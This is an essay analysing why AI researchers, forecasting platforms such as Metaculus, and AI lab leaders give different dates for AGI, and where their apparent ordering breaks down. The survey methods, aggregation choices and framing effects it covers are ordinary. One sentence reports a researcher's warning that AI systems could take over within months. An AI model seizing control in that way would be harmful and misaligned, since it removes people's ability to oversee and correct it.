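# Why AI researchers, forecasting platforms and lab leaders give different dates for AGI

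## The three groups and the dates they give

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all intellectual work. Forecasts of when it will arrive come mainly from three groups. AI researchers answer surveys. Forecasting platforms, which are websites that combine many people's probability estimates, publish a continually updated forecast. Lab leaders (the chief executives, founders and chief scientists of companies that build the most advanced AI models) name dates in interviews and essays.

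In the best-known survey, AI researchers gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. In mid-2026, the forecast on the platform Metaculus was November 2030. By one account, Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, expected AGI before the end of 2026.

The three groups' dates also differ in kind. A survey combines many people's estimates at one moment, so its result gradually goes out of date. A forecasting platform's estimate can change every day. A lab leader often just names a year, without a probability, in reply to whatever question the interviewer asked.

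### Median dates and distributions

A full forecast of AGI is a probability distribution over the years in which it could arrive. Suppose a researcher gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2080. Her median date is 2040, the year by which the probability reaches 50%. Headlines usually quote only that year. This leaves out the 10% chance she gives to AGI being only a few years away, and the 10% chance that it will not have arrived by 2080.

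Distributions like hers have a long tail on the late side, because AGI cannot arrive in the past but could take arbitrarily long. Her most likely year (the mode) will therefore usually come before her median. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the well-known scenario "AI 2027" described its authors' modal forecast, and that their median was later. An executive who names the most likely year and a survey team that reports a median could hold the same view and still give different dates.

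The method used to combine individual forecasts also affects the group's date. For example, three researchers might give median dates of 2030, 2050 and 2100. The mean of those dates is 2060 and the median is 2050. Another method is to average the probabilities the researchers give for AGI arriving by each year. If their probabilities for 2045 are 95%, 40% and 15%, the average is 50%, so the pooled median date is 2045.

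### Surveys: ESPAI and LEAP

Most of the dates quoted for researchers come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by the research group AI Impacts. Katja Grace has led four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method. Comparisons of the three groups still tend to use the 2023 round.

For that round the team listed everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. People didn't need to have thought about AGI to be included. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team found email addresses for 20,066 people, 92% of the list, and offered $50 for taking part. They got 2,778 responses, about 15% of the working addresses.

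Each respondent saw only part of the questionnaire. Some were asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others were asked about full automation of labor (FAOL), which requires that machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Half of the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching the milestone, and the other half gave the probability of reaching it by each of three years that the team had chosen.

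Three points do not determine a full curve, so the team found the gamma distribution that best fits each respondent's three points. (The gamma family has two adjustable parameters, starts at zero and allows a long late tail, which suits waiting times.) They then averaged all the curves year by year, as in the example of the three researchers, and found the year when the average crosses 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that the fitting and the aggregating both call for judgement, so the headline year depends partly on those choices.

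*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a pooled 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, based on 1,714 answers. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the corresponding years are 2037 and 2116, based on 774 answers. The 50% dates are 69 years apart, even though the two questions sound nearly alike. Grace and her colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research who may lack general forecasting skill, and treat the answers as one piece of evidence.

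In 2023, researchers' pooled forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2027. So a lab leader who names 2027 is within the researchers' range, at its early end.

More than 1,000 researchers took part in the December 2024 round. Todd reports that their median estimate for when AI would solve a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. He adds that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

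The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people about once a month to track how their views change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. The panel also includes people from industry and policy research, and LEAP surveys members of the general public and a group of superforecasters alongside them.

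A superforecaster is someone selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The term comes from contests in the early 2010s, in which volunteers forecast political and economic events and the organisers identified the best performers. Superforecasters need no background in AI. People take their forecasts seriously because of their track record, which is mostly on questions that resolved within months or a few years. It is not known whether their skill carries over to a novel event decades away, and few of their AGI forecasts can be checked soon.

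*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports LEAP's most recent dates, from a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, on a definition that covers only non-physical work. They then gave the year in which they expected that to happen, assuming it did. The median expert answered 80% to the first question and 2050 to the second, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also answered 80%, and their median year was 2047.

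Those years assume that AGI arrives this century, so they are not ordinary median dates. If there is a 20% chance that AGI does not arrive before 2100, the overall probability of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. For the experts, that happens in about 2057, halfway between their 50% date of 2050 and their 75% date of 2065. This estimate is rough because it multiplies medians from two separate answers, but the late 2050s is probably a better date than the summary's 2050 for comparing LEAP's experts with ESPAI.

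### Forecasting platforms: Metaculus and prediction markets

Metaculus is open to anyone. On a question about a date, each forecaster enters a probability distribution over possible dates and can revise it at any time. Metaculus averages each person's latest distribution, giving more weight to recent ones, to produce a Community Prediction, which Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes as a "wisdom of crowds" aggregate of everyone on the platform. Because of the weighting, on a question with N forecasters, roughly the square root of N have to update before the result shifts much. With 1,900 forecasters, updates from about 44 people can therefore move a number that the press attributes to the whole group.

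Two Metaculus questions are relevant. One is about "the first general AI system", which must pass several tests, including a demanding Turing test and a robotics task that involves assembling a model Ferrari. In mid-2026 its median date was 8 November 2030, and the middle half of the distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The other is about a "weakly general" system with no robotics requirement, and its median date was 3 September 2027. In 2023, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the community expected the weaker system to be announced in January 2026, but the question was still open after that month.

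The forecasts change quickly. Longterm Wiki's copy of the main question's page from 26 February 2026 shows a median of April 2033, so the date moved about two and a half years closer within months. The medians of separate Metaculus questions also don't line up exactly. A third question has a median of 28 months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. Adding that to the weak AGI date of September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the platform's own date for general AI. This mismatch is a reason not to treat the main date as accurate to the month, though it doesn't prove a mistake, since medians of lopsided distributions do not simply add and only 357 people had answered the third question.

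A prediction market derives a probability from trading instead of averaging forecasts. For example, traders might buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives before 2036 and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 40 cents, observers take the probability to be about 40%. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up. Each contract gives a probability for only one deadline, so finding a median date requires several contracts with different deadlines.

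Long deadlines distort the price. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2035 and could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar nine years from now is worth about 70 cents to her today, so she should pay no more than 35 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if AGI arrives by the deadline. An observer who reads that price as a 35% probability will underestimate her confidence and infer too late a date. Some exchanges reduce this effect by paying interest on open positions. The price also depends on who decides that AGI has arrived, because traders are betting on the exchange's ruling.

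Prediction markets nonetheless give estimates close to those of Metaculus. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review of forecasting methods, puts the markets' central estimates in the 2030s, along with those of models that extrapolate from computing power.

### Lab leaders

Lab leaders expect AGI in two to five years, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. They are not all asked the same question, their statements vary widely in form, and nobody pools their answers.

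Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, comes closest to what a forecaster would want. TechBullion reports that he gives roughly a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. According to the same article, Musk predicted AGI for 2025, then for 2026, and then told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that it would come "by year-end", provided that xAI's computing infrastructure grew as planned. That deadline is now less than a month away. TechBullion is not a strong source (it misreports the ESPAI date as 2040), so its wording may be looser than what either man said. However, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also records Musk's earlier deadline, listing his prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 as a miss.

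Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, avoids the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI" instead. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that it could be one to two years away but could also be considerably further off. This gives an early bound on the date but not a median. In October 2025, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, announced a goal of having a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and said the company might fail completely to meet it. A company's target may differ from its leader's median date, since people often set targets they expect to miss.

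*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put a 60% chance on an AI system being able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Altman's goal and Clark's forecast are both about automating AI research, which is narrower than AGI on most definitions and could come years earlier. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,171 people from frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, but it gives no year.

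### The dates side by side

| Who | Event | Date | When given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (ESPAI) | FAOL: every occupation | 50% by 2116 | October 2023 | Grace and colleagues |
| AI researchers (ESPAI) | HLMI: every task | 50% by 2047 | October 2023 | Grace and colleagues |
| Experts (LEAP) | AGI, non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
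| Superforecasters (LEAP) | AGI, non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Prediction markets | AGI, various definitions | 2030s | early 2026 | *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* |
| Metaculus | General AI, with robotics | 50% by November 2030 | mid-2026 | Metaculus |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | 50% by September 2027 | mid-2026 | Metaculus |
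| Hassabis | AGI | about 50% by 2030 | 2026 | TechBullion |
| Clark | AI able to build its successor | 60% by end of 2028 | May 2026 | *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* |
| Altman | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a goal) | October 2025 | company announcement |
| Amodei | "Powerful AI" | possibly 2027–2028 | January 2026 | his essay |
| Musk | AGI | end of 2026 | January 2026 | TechBullion |

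### What the ordering claim says

The claim is that, for dates given at the same time and for comparable events, published AI researchers have the latest median, forecasting platforms have an earlier one, and lab leaders name the earliest dates.

The table broadly fits that claim, but nearly all of the difference is between researchers and the other two groups. The researchers' HLMI date is about 16 years later than the main Metaculus date, which is zero (Hassabis) to four years (Musk) later than the lab leaders' dates. Popular explanations tend to focus on why chief executives give such early dates, but even a complete answer to that would account for only a few years of the difference.

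The size of the gap also depends on which probability is compared. In 80,000 Hours' comparison, published researchers gave AGI a 25% chance by about 2032, Metaculus forecasters by 2027 (as of January 2025), and company leaders by 2026. Researchers and Metaculus were therefore five years apart at the 25% mark, but 16 years apart at the 50% mark, which Metaculus put at about 2031 in early 2025. The groups disagree much less about how soon AGI might come than about how long it might take. A good explanation of the ordering should account for this pattern too, and shifting a group's whole curve by a fixed number of years does not.

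The claim is about published researchers, and surveys of other groups need not give late dates. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in an open forecasting survey for 2025 gave a median of 2030 for human-level machine intelligence, which the organisers defined by cognitive tasks. That matches the Metaculus date, and people who sign up for such a survey are probably more like Metaculus users than like a random NeurIPS author.

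Two of the seven possible explanations imply that the groups disagree less than the table suggests. The first is that the wording of a question can move a respondent's date by decades even when the event stays the same. The second is that the groups may be using one name for different events, in which case a shared definition would remove part of the gap.

The other explanations concern the people making the forecasts. People who already expect AGI soon may be more likely to found AI companies or forecast AI on Metaculus, while ESPAI surveys anyone with a recent paper. Lab leaders see unreleased models and internal results, so they may know more. They also use their dates to raise money, recruit staff and lobby governments, while an academic may risk some standing by naming an early date. Even when lab leaders are sincere, they may underestimate how long their own project will take, as people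 do with many kinds of projects. Finally, the groups may revise their dates at different speeds, so a 2023 survey may record opinions its respondents have since dropped, while a platform has updated its forecast.

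## Where the ordering fails

The median dates for researchers, platforms and lab leaders can follow the ordering even if many individual researchers give earlier dates than many executives do. An ordering that holds in 2026 may also not have held in earlier years. The fairest test compares forecasts made at about the same time, and the best-documented ones come from late 2022.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

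In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the tournament's design and its results on AI. Participants went through four stages, revising their forecasts and written arguments as they discussed them with a team. The organisers gave prizes for good written arguments. They couldn't check forecasts about 2060 any time soon, so for distant questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other skilled forecasters' answers. This gives people a reason to work hard on those questions, but a forecast can match the others and still be wrong.

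One question was when "advanced AI" would arrive. This meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to unmask it, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less. The superforecasters' median was 2060 (90% range 2035 to 2120), and the experts' median was 2046 (2029 to 2097).

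Only 32 to 34 superforecasters and 23 or 24 experts answered, and most of the experts worked on nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. Nine were AI specialists, and their median was also 2046. With nine people, the median is the fifth-earliest answer, so a slightly different set of recruits could have moved it by years. After discussion during the tournament, the standard deviation of the specialists' dates had risen by 35%, while the superforecasters' had fallen by 38%.

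Another XPT question was about when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 20.5% chance by 2050 and a 74.8% chance by 2100. A straight line between those points crosses 50% in about 2077, close to the 2081 sometimes quoted for XPT superforecasters. Experts gave 45.5% and 85%, which puts their 50% date at about 2056 by the same method. In a survey after the tournament, which used a definition of AGI based on replacing human labor, 78 superforecasters gave a median 13% chance of AGI by 2070 and 59 experts gave 25%. The probabilities vary a lot between questions, but superforecasters expected AGI later than experts did every time.

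Some of the XPT's shorter-range questions have since resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of them, including four on AI: scores on three benchmarks, and the date of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes of those four an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for domain experts. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and domain experts 8.6%. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, so the superforecasters' weakness was specific to AI. Todd scored forecasts of the 18 months to October 2026 and also found that superforecasters underestimated progress more than AI experts did. These results are a reason to give less weight to the 2060 date for advanced AI,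 though they don't prove it wrong.

### Five forecasts from the same months

The research group Epoch AI collected other forecasts from around the time the XPT closed. They include the 2022 round of ESPAI, which had 738 respondents, and a forecast by Samotsvety, a team whose members had done unusually well on Metaculus and in forecasting contests. Samotsvety (2023) published its members' individual answers.

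| Who | Event | 50% by | When given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | "Advanced AI" | 2060 | October 2022 | Hadshar |
| AI researchers (ESPAI) | HLMI: every task | 2059 | 2022 | Epoch AI |
| XPT experts | "Advanced AI" | 2046 | October 2022 | Hadshar |
| Samotsvety | Passing a demanding Turing test | 2041 | January 2023 | Samotsvety |
| Metaculus | General AI, with robotics | 2039 | October 2022 | Epoch AI |

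Researchers gave a date 20 years later than Metaculus did, which fits the ordering. But so did the XPT's superforecasters, who had the best forecasting records and a financial reason to think hard. If "forecasters" means people selected for accuracy, then in 2022 they were at the late end with the researchers rather than in the middle.

The definitions differ, but that probably doesn't explain the superforecasters' position. Hadshar notes that the XPT's "advanced AI" had to meet only some of the main Metaculus question's requirements. The superforecasters' date was about 20 years later even though their target was easier.

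### Superforecasters change sides

By spring 2026 superforecasters, who had previously expected AGI later than experts did, expected it slightly earlier. In LEAP their median year for AGI, if it comes this century, was 2047, compared with 2050 for experts. They also gave an earlier date for a nearer milestone. The evaluation organisation METR rates AI models by the length of software task they can complete, measured in the time a skilled person would need. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters expected a model to succeed on 80% of eight-hour tasks by 2028, and experts by 2030.

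The gap was 14 years in one direction and is now three years in the other. The change may be partly due to who counts as an expert. Many XPT experts studied existential risk professionally, which may be associated with earlier dates, while LEAP's panel includes economists and people from industry. The two AGI questions also differed.

LEAP has cleaner evidence on whether superforecasters moved further than experts, because 264 of its experts and superforecasters answered the same question twice, nine months apart. They estimated AI's impact on society by 2040, on a scale where electricity ranks at 8 and agriculture at 9. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. So superforecasters moved about twice as far but still expected slightly less impact than the experts. It seems safer to conclude that the gap between these groups has closed than that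 it has reversed.

The LEAP superforecasters' date is now earlier than the LEAP experts', but both are still more than 15 years later than the Metaculus date of November 2030.

### Forecasters as early as lab leaders

Forecasts from the Samotsvety group show how much superforecasters can differ. Eight members estimated when a system could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% for general knowledge who could consult experts. Their average median was 2041. Six of the eight medians fell between 2034 and 2039, and the other two were 2050 and 2060. On average, they gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030. Three months earlier, the XPT's superforecasters had given a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by 2030.

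Some of that difference comes from the questions and some from timing, since OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two forecasts. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* thought the groups would still disagree substantially on an identical question, though the size of the gap would be hard to work out. The same commenter guessed that Samotsvety's members had spent longer on the subject and knew more about the technology. Samotsvety itself gave another possible reason, that members who find AI important "could have self-selected into the discussion".

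Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, have given dates as early as any lab leader's. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists past medians for two of them. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2029 in August 2021, before he joined OpenAI in 2022. It was 2027 from the end of 2022 to January 2025, and December 2030 by January 2026. Eli Lifland, also a member of Samotsvety, moved his median from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, and later to 2035.

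Both have since moved earlier again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown. That is earlier than the date Hassabis gave a few weeks before, even though he runs one of the companies building such AI.

### Late-dating executives and founders

Hassabis is the clearest case of a lab leader whose dates have often matched the platform's. For a long time his answer was five to ten years, as 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, recounts. In 2025 that meant roughly 2030 to 2035, while the Metaculus median moved from 2031 to about 2033. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) traces what came next:

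- In April 2026 he said AGI was very likely within five years.
- In June he said three to five years, give or take a year. That range, mid-2029 to mid-2031, contains the mid-2026 Metaculus date.
- In October he told the *Wall Street Journal* two to three years, meaning late 2028 to late 2029.

Hassabis defines AGI strictly, as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. In February he proposed an "Einstein test", in which an AI given only the science known before 1901 would have to derive Einstein's 1905 results by itself. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* also reports the October date. On these figures, Hassabis's date was no earlier than Metaculus's until some time in the second half of 2026.

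Yann LeCun predicted a later date than the platform while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. In March 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much longer. He has since left to found AMI Labs, which builds "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves. In July 2026 he explained why he considers large language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In Seoul on 12 October, he said that AI advances gradually across many fields, so a superhuman system will not suddenly appear. He also said that outside mathematics and software, current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people already have (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Those remarks give no year, but they don't suggest that he now expects AGI early.

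Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, now runs Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a system able to learn as well as a person was perhaps five to 20 years away (2030 to 2045). Most of that range is later than the Metaculus date at the time. In September 2026, *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) featured a line in which he talks about AI one day doing everything people can do but doesn't say when.

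Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, had left the company when he said in October 2025 that AI agents that really work might take another ten years. 夕小瑶科技说's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026) describes him posting on 26 December 2025 that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. By March 2026 he had mostly stopped writing code by hand, and in May he joined Anthropic's pretraining team. His estimate was for agents, not AGI, and that account gives no newer date from him. He still isn't an example of a late-dating insider in late 2026, because he was outside the labs when he gave the estimate and had dropped at least part of the reasoning behind it before he returned to one.

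The chief executives who expect AGI soon do not all agree on the date. Altman said AI would surpass human intelligence by 2030, while rivals expected it sooner (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*).

### Researchers at both extremes

Some researchers give very early dates for AGI, even though the median among researchers is late. 80,000 Hours notes that in the 2023 ESPAI round, some respondents expected machines to beat people at every task within a few years, while others named dates hundreds of years away. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the well-known alignment researcher Paul Christiano said in November 2026 that AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. His statement is about risk and doesn't give a median date for AGI, but nobody who thought AGI was decades away would make it.

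Researchers inside the labs disagree too. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* said that some company researchers expected automated AI research even sooner than the project's forecasters did, while many other researchers expected it later.

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation and puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. Kokotajlo, his opponent in that conversation, put that chance above 50% and expected superintelligence in 2027. The frontier lab researcher therefore gave a later date than the outside forecaster. Erdil's median is also more than ten years after the date given by his chief executive, Hassabis, although "full automation" is probably a harder target than Hassabis's AGI.

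### Medians, individuals and stability

The claim about group medians holds in part. Researchers' median date has been 16 to 20 years later than Metaculus's in every comparison since 2022, a gap too large for any plausible sampling correction to remove. The claim that Metaculus's dates are later than lab leaders' is much weaker, since the difference is at most four years. Counting Sutskever, or using Hassabis's dates from June instead of October, weakens it further. If superforecasters replace Metaculus, the ordering fails completely.

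The more dates vary within groups, the less a person's group helps predict their date. The medians of Samotsvety's eight members had a standard deviation of nine years. Suppose individual dates in two groups follow bell curves with that spread. If the group medians are 16 years apart, a randomly chosen member of the later group will give a later date than a randomly chosen member of the earlier group about 90% of the time. If the medians are two years apart, this falls to about 56%. Researchers vary much more than Samotsvety's members did. If the researchers' standard deviation is 30 years and the other group's is still nine, the 90% falls to about 70%. These percentages are rough because real dates have a long late tail. They suggest that most researchers give later dates than most Metaculus forecasters, with many exceptions. Knowing whether someone is a Metaculus forecaster or a lab leader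 helps very little in predicting their date.

Forecasts also vary widely within groups. The medians of eight Samotsvety forecasters who had discussed the question together ran from 2034 to 2060, a range of 26 years. Estimates from executives and founders run from Musk's 2026 to 2045, the late end of Sutskever's estimate, a range of 19 years. Both ranges are wider than the 16 years between the ESPAI median and the Metaculus date.

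The ordering has not been stable over a longer period. According to 80,000 Hours, the Metaculus forecast in 2020 put AGI about 50 years away, or around 2070. Hadshar lists three surveys of researchers, published between 2017 and 2019, with medians from 2060 to 2068. Metaculus's date was therefore slightly later than the researchers' at that point, and within about two years it was 20 years earlier. The 2020 figure deserves some caution because the question was new and had attracted only 314 forecasters even by October 2022, but it is enough to rule out the claim that platforms have always given earlier dates than researchers.

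Individuals' forecasts have often moved in the same direction since then, which helps keep the groups in order. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked named forecasters and found that Amodei and the Metaculus community both moved their dates later during 2025. All the tracked forecasters who updated between January and April 2026 moved theirs earlier.

### What the exceptions imply

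Skill at forecasting doesn't seem to explain why Metaculus gives early dates, because the XPT's superforecasters had stronger records than Metaculus users and gave dates 20 years later. Metaculus users' interest in AI is the obvious alternative explanation, since Samotsvety's forecasters shared that interest and gave nearly the same date as Metaculus.

People may have that interest because they already expect AGI soon, or they may come to expect it sooner as they study it. Lifland's record supports the second explanation. In 2021, when his median was 2060, he gave early dates less weight because he thought people who believe in them are more likely to go into AI. He then spent four years on the subject and moved his median 29 years earlier, partly because progress on benchmarks kept surprising him. However, he attributes one of his moves in 2024 at least partly to spending a lot of time around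 people with earlier dates, so his case doesn't cleanly separate learning from social influence.

Forecasters don't need private information to arrive at an early date, since Kokotajlo forecast AGI for 2029 before he worked at a lab. Having it doesn't guarantee an early date either, since Erdil works at a lab and says 2040. Private information could still move the average lab leader's date by a year or two, which is about the gap between lab leaders and Metaculus. LeCun's record at Meta shows that a senior job at an AI company doesn't always produce an early date, though a company with a different research bet may have different motives.

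The reversal since 2020 is hardest to explain by permanent traits of the groups. If researchers were just more cautious than Metaculus users, they should have given later dates in 2020 as well. Either Metaculus's user base changed, or its users reacted more strongly than researchers did to the AI progress of 2021 and 2022.

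## How the wording of a question moves the date

A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by how a question is asked rather than by a change in the event itself. "What is the chance of AGI by 2045?" and "In what year does the chance of AGI reach 50%?" are two ways of asking about the same event. Someone with a settled forecast who answers 50% to the first question would answer 2045 to the second.

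People can also give different dates because they are forecasting different events. ESPAI's HLMI covers every task, while the AI Futures Project's open survey used almost the same name for cognitive tasks alone. Someone could consistently expect software to outperform accountants years before robots outperform plumbers.

A survey team can isolate the effect of wording by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of a question. The groups then hold the same opinions on average, so a large gap between their answers must come from the questions. The gap is a framing effect only if the questions describe the same event. ESPAI has run two experiments of this kind. One compared asking for the probability of an event by a given year with asking for the year it reaches a given probability, and these clearly describe the same event. The other compared a question about "tasks" with one about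 "occupations", where this is much less clear.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

Grace and colleagues call ESPAI's requests for the years of a 10%, 50% and 90% chance fixed-probabilities questions, and its requests for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years fixed-years questions. (For other milestones the longest period was 50 years. The 40 was a mistake in an earlier round, and the team kept it so that rounds stayed comparable.)

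In 2023, 875 people were asked for the year by which the probability would reach a given level, and their answers put the 50% point in 2040, 17 years ahead. Another 837 were asked for the probability by a given year, and their answers put the 50% point in 2057, 34 years ahead. The well-known date of 2047 comes from pooling the two groups.

The difference is already there before any curve fitting. Adamczewski lists the median raw answers, both for HLMI and for full automation of labor (FAOL):

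| Event | Years until 10% / 50% / 90% chance | Chance within 10 years | Within 20 years | Longest period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI: every task | 5 / 20 / 50 | 10% | 30% | 50% within 40 years |
| FAOL: every occupation | 40 / 70 / 100 | 0% | 2% | 10% within 50 years |

When respondents were asked to name the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of arriving, the median answer was 20 years away. When respondents were asked instead for the probability of HLMI within a given number of years, the median answer was 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years.

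The wording of the question has affected forecasts in more than one survey. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports a median of 40 years when respondents were asked how long it would be until a 50% chance of HLMI, but a median chance of 30% when they were asked how likely it was within 40 years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on that survey, reports similar effects in every prediction question and in pilot studies. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) surveyed a separate sample of machine-learning researchers in 2019 and found that fixed-probabilities questions, which ask for the time until a given probability, shortened the forecast time to human-level AI by 57%. Taken alone, an undergraduate degree from Asia was associated with a 49% shorter forecast than one from North America, but once the model included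 features of the survey, the form of the question was the only significant predictor.

Nobody knows which form gives the better forecast. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature and averaged the two. The record on narrower tasks helps a little. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, judged that ten milestones had been reached by early 2023, compared with the nine the experts had expected. The forecasts had a Brier score (a measure of squared error, where lower is better) of 0.21. Stretching every forecast by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and shrinking them by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.29. The experts' dates for narrow tasks were therefore about right on average. HLMI is a much harder target, and we can't infer from that result whether 2040 or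 2057 is the better forecast.

### Why the two forms might give different dates

Grace and colleagues report the effect but don't propose a cause. The obvious candidate is anchoring, in which people start from a number in front of them and adjust too little. In the fixed-probabilities form, a respondent first gives the year for a 10% chance, which may be only five years away. If she adjusts too little from there, her 50% year will be too early. In the fixed-years form, she first gives the chance within 10 years, which is usually small. If she adjusts too little from there, her probabilities for later years will stay low and her 50% year will be too late.

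The numbers presented with a question can greatly change people's answers. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, describes an earlier study by the same institute on the probability of human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 5% among respondents who answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million among those who saw examples of rare events, such as a lightning strike, and answered in the form "1 in X". AI researchers estimating a date are probably less sensitive to such changes, because these respondents were members of the public and the true probability of extinction may be tiny.

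The raw answers also show that respondents were reacting to the event they were asked about, not just anchoring on the years the survey offered. They gave HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years and FAOL 2%. If they had just spread their probabilities over those years, the two numbers would have been similar.

Another possible explanation is that the fixed-probabilities form leaves little room for doubt. It requires a year in which the chance reaches 90%, which suggests that such a year exists. A sceptic could write "never", which the team recorded as 100 million years. The mean answer for 90% was 457,000 years, which is what four such answers among 875 people would produce. In the fixed-years form, a sceptic can enter a low probability, and about 15% of respondents gave HLMI a chance of 10% or less within 40 years. With fixed-probabilities questions, about 85% of respondents said the chance would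 reach 10% within 20 years. So some respondents who appear to expect HLMI when asked for a year would probably appear sceptical if asked for a probability.

A later survey could separate these explanations. If anchoring is the cause, offering 5, 10 and 20 years instead of 10, 20 and 40 should make the date earlier. If the cause is that the fixed-probabilities form leaves no room for doubt, adding a box for "this may never happen" should make the date later.

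### Every task and every occupation

The larger puzzle is the 69-year gap between HLMI (2047) and FAOL (2116). An occupation looks like a bundle of tasks, or one complicated task. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. Yet researchers put HLMI first, by more than 60 years in all three published rounds. The gap was 104 years in 2022, when the dates were 2060 and 2164.

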